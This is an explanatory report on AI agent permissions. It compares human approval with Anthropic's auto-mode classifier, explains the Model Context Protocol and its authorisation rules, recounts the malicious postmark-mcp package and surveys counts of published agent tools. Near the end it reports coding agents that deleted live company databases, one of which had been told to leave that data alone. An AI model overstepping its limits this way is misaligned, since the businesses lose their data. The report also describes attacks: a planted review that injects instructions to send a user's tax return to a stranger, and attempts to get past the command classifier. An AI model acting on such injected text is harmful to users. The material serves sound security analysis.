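Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Applied to 1,000 dangerous commands, the results come to roughly this:

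| Reviewer | Commands stopped | Commands let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers, all sessions | 136 | 864 |
| Testers early in a session | 170 | 830 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 50 | 950 |
| Auto mode | 890 | 110 |
| Auto mode and a tester, where either can stop the command | 896 | 104 |

Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Adding a human check to the classifier would also have helped little in this setting. The tester would have stopped about one in twenty of the commands that the classifier missed (last row, derived from the six commands that only people caught).

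People may review commands more carefully in real work than they did in this test. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. A developer who sees a command aimed at their company's live database has more reason to read it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous.

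Human review worked much better in a study with a very different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. In a second group, where a model handled the actions it judged safe and passed the rest to the person, participants blocked 53.9%.

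The two studies are compatible because Yan's participants had an easier job. Supervising the assistant was their whole task, and there were only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were ones they should refuse, whereas a developer may approve a hundred safe commands before a bad one appears. People can evidently do much better than 13.6% when the prompts are few and understandable. But Yan's participants still approved two in five of the actions they should have refused, and a coding agent normally produces many more prompts, written in shell commands.

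Developers' own accounts are closer to Anthropic's result than to Yan's. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a different permission system, only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. Their participants often relied on limits they had set beforehand, or reviewed the finished work. Later review works for edits the developer can undo, but it can't prevent an agent from leaking a key.

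The 89% is uncertain as well. Actions that look like a reasonable next step are harder for a classifier to catch than clearly dangerous commands. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

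### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live company database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

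That is 63 against 24 in every 1,000 flagged sessions, which doesn't give the rate across all sessions. The gap is much smaller than in the experiment, where people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random. Developers who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on sensitive systems, where mistakes do more damage, and that would make manual approval look worse than it is. Still, the comparison covers people working on real projects, unlike the experiment, and it points in the same direction.

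Neither comparison shows whether total harm will fall. The experiment measured the share of proposed dangerous commands that get through, but an agent that no longer waits for approval can take on more work and propose more of them. On the experiment's figures, auto mode would lose its advantage only if agents proposed almost eight times as many dangerous commands. That increase seems unlikely for someone who was already at the keyboard, but more plausible for a company that starts running agents overnight because nobody has to approve their commands.

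Anthropic has a commercial interest in this change. It reports that auto-mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes for review.

### The 11% and what the classifier can't see

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded the day after Anthropic published its August results. He agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm every few steps, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, though no such attack had succeeded against auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test.

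Willison's own example is a software package whose instructions include fetching some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches the files is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect against this, because the command looks like ordinary preparation for the task.

An independent test supports his concern. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so their results don't measure Claude. On tasks with a range of dangers, harm occurred in about one in seven with auto mode, compared with one in five when nothing checked the commands. Auto mode helped only a little when they hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Their own system first runs each command in a closed copy of the project, with the network off, and shows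 a reviewing model what changed. It cut harm by more than half compared with auto mode, mainly because the reviewer could see effects that weren't clear from the command's text.

Anthropic had already commissioned Apollo Research to attack its classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks are much more malicious than what Claude does unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate for normal use. It does show that deliberate attempts to get past the classifier can sometimes succeed.

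### Where the limit is now

Approval by habit may never have limited harm much. Users approved almost everything, many had waived the prompts, and most testers accepted a command that should have alarmed them. Requiring a human click prevents harm only if the person would sometimes refuse, even though it looks like human control. The prompts were probably still of some use, because they gave attentive users a chance to stop the agent. Yan's results also suggest that people answer better when they are asked a few important, readable questions than when they are shown a stream of commands.

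On the other reading, the limit remains, but software now enforces it instead of the person. This fits the evidence on auto mode well, since the classifier stopped most of what people let through. But a person who approves a command has at least made a decision about that command. Under auto mode, the user decides what they want done, the agent decides how, and another model judges whether the user would have agreed. Trębacz and colleagues caution that such a reviewer offers no guarantee, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

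Both readings are largely right, and together they weaken the view that human-granted access limits harm. People now grant access mostly by deciding at the start to let an agent use the shell. How much that decision limits harm depends heavily on what the shell can reach. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions from its internal use of Codex, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the automated reviewer handled the other 720. The reviewer refused seven, and in three of those cases Codex stopped to ask the user.

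For the 9,280, the sandbox limited the damage whether or not anyone had judged the command correctly. Willison draws a similar conclusion and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. But useful work often needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves, though its own experiment suggests that they will review them badly unless there are only a few.

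## The Model Context Protocol

A sandboxed agent can edit a project's files fairly safely, but it can't look up a customer's order or add a dinner to a calendar. Developers increasingly provide such access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

The Model Context Protocol reduces the number of integrations developers have to write. If ten AI applications need to work with the same 50 services, writing a separate connector for every pair takes up to 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service implements the standard once, which makes 60 implementations. An eleventh application then needs one more implementation instead of up to 50 more connectors.

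MCP also changed how people grant access. Previously, somebody had to decide that a particular application should reach a particular service, then spend a lot of time building the connector. With MCP, a user can often connect the two in a few minutes, using a program written by a third party.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of software. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude or a code editor. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar. For each server, the host runs a client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server.

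A server can run on the user's computer or on a company's machines elsewhere. The maintainers want each server to receive only the information it needs, without access to the whole conversation or the contents of other servers. The host controls whatever passes between servers.

To find out what a server offers, the client sends it a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the name, description and request form (called a schema) of each tool, and the host passes these to the model. If the user then asks which evenings are free, the model can choose the calendar tool, and the client sends the server a message like this:

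```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_free_evenings",
    "arguments": { "week_starting": "2026-12-07" }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `jsonrpc` | The version of JSON-RPC, an older general format in which one program asks another to do something |
| `id` | A label that lets the client match the answer to the request |
| `method` | The kind of request, here to run a tool |
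| `params` | The details of the request |
| `name` | The tool to run |
| `arguments` | The values the model has filled in, following the tool's schema |

A real request also carries a short block with the protocol version and information about the client. The server runs the tool and sends back a message with the same `id`. This message contains the result, often ordinary text such as "Tuesday and Thursday", and can indicate that the tool failed.

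None of these fields shows whether the model made the request because the user wanted to know about free evenings or because of a sentence on a web page.

### From one company's project to a common standard

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google followed in April. Once the largest AI companies supported the same standard, a service provider could write one server and reach most of the market.

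In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers and no change to how MCP is run. The existing maintainers still decide what goes into the standard, but anyone can write a server and put it online without their approval.

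MCP kept growing after the transfer. Monthly downloads of the official software kits for building with it exceeded 97 million in December 2025 and, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), 400 million by July 2026. Downloads exaggerate use because automated systems fetch the same kit again whenever they rebuild a program. Claude's directory of servers is a better guide to what an ordinary user can add with a few clicks, and it grew from over 75 servers to over 950 in the same period.

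### What a user grants by adding a server

A user adds a server by picking it from a directory or by adding the command that starts it to the host's settings. If the server runs on another machine and restricts access to its tools, the user normally signs in through a browser and approves a list of permissions, called scopes, such as "read files". The client then receives an access token and sends it with every request. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server on the user's own machine should instead take its credentials from its environment. In practice, this often means a key that the user has pasted into a settings file.

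The model has access to the tools but doesn't need the token or the key. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on its own judgement of the conversation. After the user's one decision about each server, the model decides whether to make each call.

The user's approval may also extend to tools they haven't seen, because a server can change its list of tools later. For example, a server that had two tools for reading a calendar when the user added it may gain a third for deleting entries. The client can ask the server to announce such changes, but the maintainers don't require the host to get the user's approval again.

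A client can also request more scopes than it needs. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope in the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum, but the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. The guide defends the fallback because a general-purpose client can't know which scopes it needs, and the user can judge the request on the consent screen. It also warns that users give up on consent screens that list too many scopes.

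During a long task, an agent may attempt something its token doesn't cover. The client should then request the missing scope along with those it already has, so the agent's permissions tend to accumulate.

When a server runs on the user's own machine, its list of tools can be misleading, because the list shows only what the model can ask the server to do, and its author may have written it to do other things. Unless the host sandboxes the server, it runs with the same privileges as the host. A calendar server may offer the model only two calendar tools while its own code can read every document the user can.

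In companies, an administrator may make the decision instead of the employee. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension to MCP that lets an administrator approve a server once for a whole organisation, so that employees find it connected when they first log in. Carleton presents this as relief from repeated consent prompts. People answer such prompts poorly, so a careful administrator may well choose better than a hurried employee. But the employee who uses the agent may not know what it can access.

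### What the specification requires

The maintainers write their rules in a convention common to internet standards, in which MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD a recommendation. The main safeguards in the specification and its security guide divide like this:

| Status | Safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| Required of servers | Check the inputs to tools, control access, limit how often clients can call tools, and clean up outputs |
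| Required of servers that use authorisation | Accept only tokens issued for that server, and never pass them on to another service |
| Required of clients | Distrust a server's own labels for its tools unless the server is trusted; before a one-click installation, show the full command and get the user's approval |
| Recommended | Let a person refuse any tool call; ask before sensitive operations; show the user what data is about to leave; keep logs; run local servers in a sandbox |
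| Optional | Authorisation as a whole |

An application can comply with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and still run every tool call without asking anyone. In the MCP overview, the maintainers write that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and they state on the same page that such words are binding only in capitals. They also concede that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". In the detailed rules for tools, a person's ability to refuse a call is only a recommendation ("SHOULD").

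The concession is fair, since a protocol sets the format of messages and can't determine what appears on someone's screen. The maintainers could make consent mandatory, but they would still rely on developers to comply.

Even the requirements differ greatly in how well they protect users, depending on who has to obey them. The server is required to clean up a tool's output, but a malicious server can simply ignore this. Checking results before the model reads them is only a recommendation for the client. The rule on tokens is much better because it doesn't depend on the malicious server's cooperation. If that server takes a token a client sent it and tries to use it on another MCP server, the other server has to refuse it.

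### Four rounds of new rules on authorisation

MCP has had to add these protections while in use. In June 2025, it began requiring clients to name the server for which they want a token, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for others (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have adopted the newer rules.

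The current version is dated 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement lists six changes to authorisation. The most important affects clients that deal with many login services. When a user signs in, the login service gives the client a short-lived code to exchange for a token. An attacker who runs one login service could trick a client into handing over a code issued by an honest service. Clients must now record which service they expect an answer from and, if the answer includes a name, check that it matches. For now, login services are recommended but not required to include their name, and the check doesn't protect against this attack when an honest service leaves it out. The maintainers expect to require the name later.

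A related change in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) prohibits a client from reusing credentials from one login service with another. Most of the remaining changes are practical, such as guidance on getting tokens that can be renewed during long tasks.

Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, published by the foundation, that none of this is conceptually new. It applies established practice from OAuth, the usual way on the web to let one program act for a user in another without handing over a password. This helps because security teams know OAuth well. But OAuth is designed to ensure that the right program gets the right token, so an agent with a valid token can pass every one of these checks and still email the wrong person.

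The same revision removed sessions, which let a server remember a client between requests. A server that keeps a shopping basket now gives the model an identifier for it, and the model includes the identifier in later calls. The change makes large services easier to run, but each server's developer has to check that the basket belongs to whoever presents the identifier. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* argued that the revision moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

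In May 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed. In *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), the protocol's maintainers list agent identity and security for large organisations among the priorities for the next version.

### Servers that are harmless on their own

Suppose the user who wanted dinner for four has connected three servers. One reads restaurant reviews on the web, another searches the user's documents, and the third sends messages to restaurants. Each is reasonable to allow. Now someone posts a review containing an instruction to find the user's latest tax return and send it to a certain address.

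| Connected servers | What the planted text could achieve |
| --- | --- |
| Reviews only | A bad recommendation |
| Reviews and documents | Private details in an answer that only the user sees |
| Reviews and messages | An unwanted message, with nothing in it from the documents |
| All three | The tax return in a stranger's inbox |

This can happen without any server breaking a rule. The review server returns a review, the document server returns a document to an authorised client, and the messaging server sends the message it receives. The servers are isolated from one another by design, but the model reads what they all return and can pass information from one to another. Simon Willison has called this combination of private data, outside text and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta".

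The model may ignore the instruction, as the best models of 2026 nearly always did in Trajectory Labs' tests. The host could also intervene, for instance by asking the user before any message goes out once the model has read outside text. The maintainers put the host in charge of interactions between servers but let each host's developer decide how to handle combinations like this one.

Consent screens don't help much here, because each covers a single server. A user who adds ten servers makes ten decisions, and those servers form 120 groups of three. Most of the groups are harmless, but no screen shows the user which ones are harmful.

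Counting servers can also understate the risk, which depends on what the tools allow together. A single email server may read private mail, take in text from strangers and send messages, so it has the whole combination by itself. A tool that can open any web address can leak data even without a messaging tool, because the agent can write private details into the address it requests.

A model connected to several servers can also call the wrong tool by accident. If two servers offer a tool named `search`, a query meant for the company's own records could go to an outside firm. The maintainers recommend that hosts add a prefix to tell such tools apart, but caution against using the server's name as the prefix, since two servers can share a name.

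### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark is a service that companies use to send automated emails, such as receipts and password resets. It had published the code for an MCP server on GitHub, where developers share code. Someone else copied that code and uploaded it under the same name, postmark-mcp, to npm, a public registry of packages that developers can install.

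The copy worked as expected for its first fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that made an address controlled by the package's developer a hidden recipient of every email. The emails still reached the right person.

Users who thought they had allowed their assistant to send email through Postmark had in fact allowed a stranger's program to handle every email their agents sent, in that version and any the stranger released later. Some probably thought Postmark had made the tool, but Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its server on npm. Anyone whose settings fetched the newest version automatically would have received the extra line without choosing to.

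The agents correctly called the tool for sending email, with the right recipient and text, and got back a report of success. A user who checked each call before approving it would have seen the same correct details, because the server added the hidden recipient after the call arrived. Least privilege wouldn't have prevented the copying either, since the server needed permission to send email and used no other permission. Even a sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would have let the copies through, because the real messages also went through Postmark.

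Koi's automated system, which monitors packages for new behaviour, flagged version 1.0.16, and Koi's researchers then read the code and found the line. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing ones went on copying email until their users removed them. Koi advised those users to change any password or key that had passed through their email.

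The scale of the theft is much less certain than the method. Koi estimated that the package had 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth of those were in active use, and arrived at about 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 stolen emails a day. The reported dates contradict Koi's description of a tool that had earned users' trust over months. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, released the malicious version on 17 September, and had 1,643 downloads in all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The fifteen good versions therefore appeared within about two days, and the weekly figure covers roughly the only full week the package was available. Some of the downloads will have been automated copies that nobody ran. Koi, which sells protection against malicious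 packages, had no count of the emails actually stolen.

This was mostly an ordinary attack through a software package, a kind that long predates AI agents. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records it in the same form as any other malicious package. MCP gave people a new reason to install such packages, and it let agents use this one many times a day with nobody looking at the sent messages.

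Attackers have continued to imitate official servers. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package from June 2026 that posed as the official MCP server for a widely used database. As soon as someone installed it, its code ran and sent out details of the computer, including its name. This could have harmed a user before any agent called a tool.

### One place to log, restrict and revoke

Defenders of MCP can reply that these problems would exist without it and that a shared standard makes them easier to manage. A company with 500 separate connectors would have to find and change each one to record what its agents do. If all its agents use MCP, it can record their activity at a gateway, a program that every request to the servers passes through.

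Unlike a click or a shell command, an MCP request names the tool and states the arguments, so a company can use a gateway to let its agents read email but block the tool that sends it. Since July 2026, requests sent over the web must also carry the tool's name outside the message body, so that a gateway can filter them without reading the body. Servers must reject any request in which the two names differ. The new version of the protocol also standardises the labels that let an investigator trace a single call from the host through the server to whatever the server contacted.

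Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes how such a program can work. The gateway intercepts each call, limits how many calls an agent can make, applies approval rules and blocks the call if any part of the gateway fails. It also compares each tool's definition with an earlier copy, which would show if a calendar server had added the ability to delete entries.

Revoking access is simpler too, because each token belongs to one server and an administrator can cancel it without affecting the others. But if one token's scopes cover everything an agent does with a service, cancelling it stops all that work at once, and people will hesitate to do it.

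I think this defence is largely right for an organisation that sends all its agents' traffic through a gateway. A browser or a shell offers nothing comparable. But the gateway only covers traffic that passes through it. A server on an employee's laptop usually connects directly to the host on the same machine, and Koi observed that such servers don't appear in companies' software inventories. An agent that also has a shell or a logged-in browser may reach the same service without going through the gateway.

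A gateway that checked only the calls would also have missed the postmark-mcp theft, because it would have logged only valid requests to send email. A rule limiting which packages and versions employees may install would have been more likely to stop it.

People who use MCP at home have no gateway, so their nearest equivalent is the host's settings. Removing a server there stops the agent from calling it. But a malicious server may have copied the key it was given, so the user also has to cancel that key with the service that issued it.

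## A count of 177,000 agent tools

Nobody has a list of the servers that the world's AI assistants are connected to, so it is hard to tell whether people mostly keep agents to narrow access. The best evidence comes from a March 2026 study by Stein at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published on MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026.

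Public tools can be an early sign of what ordinary users will get later. For example, someone put an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

### From 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred (bookmarked). Adding servers from Smithery, a large public registry, brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, unstarred projects and servers without a clear description of their tools, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers, with an average of about nine tools each.

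Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on npm and on PyPI, a similar registry for Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, had download figures, so all the main results about use come from a fifth of the servers.

### Tools that perceive, reason or act

Stein sorted the tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read or fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Stein also separated narrow-purpose tools, which work in a restricted environment such as one company's service, from general-purpose tools, which give access to something as broad as the web or a whole computer.

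| Type | Narrow example | General example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Search Ticketmaster for tickets | Search the internet with DuckDuckGo | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical research question | Check any website for accessibility problems | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Operate a computer with mouse clicks | 36.0% | 64.8% |

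The types don't rank tools by danger, since a perception tool that can open any web address can also leak private data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels. To check them, Stein recruited 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning, who each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers.

| Label | Agreement between people and model | Agreement among the people (kappa) |
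| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Ability to make payments | 83% | 0.42 |
| Field of work | 78% | 0.32 |
| Narrow or general | 72% | 0.3 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Kappa matters most for the field of work because about two thirds of the servers are for software and IT, so two people who usually answer "IT" will often agree without judging carefully.

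The label for direct impact is fairly reliable. The label for generality is the least reliable, and a better model might not improve it much, because people also disagreed about it. For example, Stein's instructions count access to any file on a computer as general, but someone else might reasonably call a file tool narrow.

### The shift towards action

Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes much of the growth to tools that control a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

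General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Over the whole period, they were 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. These are mostly the same tools that drove the growth in action tools, since 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act. Of the perception tools that people downloaded, 95% were narrow.

Developers had well over 100,000 narrow tools to choose from, yet nearly half of downloads went to the broad ones, which challenges the view that people limit harm by limiting access. Broad tools are appealing because one browser tool can do the work of hundreds of narrow ones, but their breadth also makes permissions less useful. As Stein points out, a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear uses and clear risks, whereas a browser tool can download a file the user needs or a piece of malware. Stein suggests that future permissions could depend on the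 context of each call, and that consequential actions such as large transfers could require a person to authenticate.

The owners of online services also granted some of this access. Companies' official servers provided only 8,469 of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. When a company publishes a server for its own service, it decides what agents may do there. Amazon complained that browser agents took this choice away from it. But Microsoft's Playwright server, which is also official, lets agents visit websites that Microsoft doesn't own.

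### Mostly software, with some money

Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. People use chatbots for a wider range of work. In the data on Claude conversations that Stein used for comparison, software and IT made up 52% of use. Art and culture made up 15% of use in that data, but only 3% of the tools.

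To judge the stakes, Stein matched action tools to occupations in a US government database, which includes a survey asking workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Stein found some tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, but even in high-stakes occupations the tools usually handled less consequential tasks. Medical tools could process images, for example, but not authorise prescriptions.

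The medium rating is limited reassurance, because it applies to a whole occupation. A systems administrator may reset passwords and wipe servers, and a tool for either task would get the same score.

Finance was the main exception, with more high-stakes tools than the overall pattern would predict. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This roughly 34-fold increase was close to the 36-fold growth in all public tools over the same period. Stein was particularly concerned about a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and less regulated.

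Stein's monitoring is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, expects one of the biggest issues to be how users securely give agents consent, especially for multiple transactions. Unlike someone approving a single payment, a person who approves a series of future payments may not know the amounts or the recipients.

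Some risks in finance don't depend on any one user granting too much access. Many agents run on the same few models, so a faulty update could cause the same mistake in many places at once. Stein also describes an "agent bank run", in which many agents withdraw their users' money at the same time, even though each user might have given their agent reasonable access to one account. Stein considers such large-scale effects mostly theoretical so far.

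### Tools that AI helped to write

Even when people supply an agent's access, coding agents increasingly help write its tools. Stein looked for traces of coding agents in each project's history, such as a line crediting an agent as co-author or a settings file for one. Of the servers created in January 2025, 6% showed such traces from their first month, compared with 62% of those created in February 2026. Claude Code was the main agent in 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

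The traces don't show how much of a server the AI wrote. A single co-authored change is enough for a server to be counted, so a server with one small AI fix counts the same as one that an agent built from a one-sentence request.

On the other hand, the method misses a lot of AI help, because someone who copies code from a chatbot leaves no trace. Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85 as largely AI-written, and the search for traces had found AI use in only 24 of those. The 62% figure is therefore probably too low, though this test can't give the true share of AI-assisted servers because it checked documentation rather than code.

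An agent can gain access through a public tool only after someone writes and publishes the tool, and someone installs it and usually supplies a credential. AI now does much of the writing. But a calendar tool that an agent wrote still can't open anyone's calendar until a person signs in, so it is still partly true that people supply the access.

But AI makes connecting a service even easier than MCP already had, and people may also know less about the access they are granting. At least one person has gone through the code of a hand-written tool, whereas the developer who publishes an AI-written tool and the user who installs it may both have read only the description.

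An agent with a shell doesn't need a published tool, because it can write its own script for the task. Stein acknowledges that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents routinely build their own.

### What the downloads leave out

A computer can download a package without an agent ever calling the tools in it. Automated systems inflate the download count, while a company that saves its own copy of a server and uses it thousands of times adds only one download. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

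Stein also had to count each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server had 20 tools that click and type and five that only read pages, each download would add 20 uses of action tools and five of perception tools, even if the agent only read pages. The rise to 65% is therefore good evidence about what people equipped agents to do, but much weaker evidence about what the agents did.

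Just 13 servers received 79% of all npm downloads, so the share of general-purpose tools could change a lot if the model mislabelled one of the most popular servers. Generality was also the label people agreed on least.

The study can't cover companies' private tools, and its download figures leave out the ready-made connectors that people switch on inside Claude or ChatGPT. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents could do. Without the connectors, the data also over-represent developers, who are more likely to install packages themselves. On Smithery, which also records the use of servers hosted elsewhere, IT tools made up about 80% of use instead of 90%.

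### Newer and larger counts

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) report the largest count so far in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, with 1,328,233 tools on 124,267 servers, about 7.5 times Stein's total. Growth explains only part of the difference, because they searched 17 marketplaces and extracted the tools from source code, while Stein relied on descriptions and left out projects without a star.

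They also report that 85% of tools serve fields other than software development, which seems to contradict Stein's 67% for software and IT. The figures differ mainly because they count infrastructure, data, security and artificial intelligence separately from software development, whereas much of that would fall under IT in Stein's scheme.

The most useful finding about access is that many tools do the same job. Eighteen tools in the collection send email through Gmail, and about three quarters of the classified tools have at least 20 close alternatives. Blocking one Gmail tool therefore does little if the agent or its user can install another, but withholding the Gmail login would stop all eighteen.

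Many published servers provide no working access. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 servers drawn at random from those in the official registry that run locally and install through npm. Of these, 48.8% worked, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed to start properly. Of the tools on the working servers, 58.8% had none of the optional labels an agent can use to check whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it.

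GitHub has many abandoned experiments too. In June 2026, *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 148,919 projects that matched MCP search terms. Removing projects that were empty or inactive, or that showed little sign of serious work, left 33,319.

Tool calls are better evidence of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level. The foundation has an interest in MCP's success, and a multiple that large may partly reflect a low starting point. Still, these are actual calls by users of a mainstream chatbot, which Stein's download data don't include.

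Downloads have also kept rising. In early December 2026, the market tracker AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* showed 99 million package downloads over 30 days, compared with Stein's 14 million for February. The two figures cover different sets of servers, so the true growth may be smaller or larger than sevenfold. Ten listings accounted for about 65% of the December total.

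Downloads are also becoming a worse measure of access. Connecting to a remote server requires no download, and Afsar found that between July and August 2026, servers that run only on remote machines overtook those that users install only on their own computers.

### Companies that kept access narrow

Stein's data show what developers installed, but companies that used agents were often much more restrictive. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build such agents between July and October 2025, focusing on 86 systems that were in use or being piloted. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said it took fewer than five.

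The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps doctors' offices obtain insurance approval always checks coverage first, then medical necessity, then risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order or take on another goal. Another team let its agent investigate faults in live systems and write reports, but not change anything. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, and it kept that agent in a sandbox.

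The reassuring view depends on deliberate, narrow grants like these, which were common among working systems in 2025. However, the sample probably leans towards careful teams, because the researchers found many respondents through university events and their own professional networks. The survey also predates the personal agents of late 2026.

A limit on steps is also different from a limit on access. The short tasks in OSWorld show that an agent with a mouse can do quite a lot in ten steps. The read-only agent is safer in this respect because it can't change the live system, however many steps it takes. It can still expose what it reads, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

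The teams had restricted their agents mainly because the agents were unreliable. Those interviewed prioritized correctness over security, and often got security as a by-product of keeping an agent read-only. Pan and colleagues think frequent human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice. But if unreliability is the main reason for the restrictions, companies may loosen them as models improve, even where the security risks remain.

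*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use MCP and noted that developers have no conventions for human oversight when they connect servers. Each team has to decide for itself when its agent should stop and ask a person.

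## Two deleted company databases

Coding agents deleted the live databases of two small businesses, erasing records that the businesses' apps depended on. Neither case involved an attacker, and neither business had a read-only restriction like the one in Pan and colleagues' study. In July 2025, an agent on the platform Replit deleted live data that it could access but had been told to leave alone. In April 2026, an agent working for the company PocketOS used a key that nobody had meant to give it.

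### Eleven warnings in capital letters

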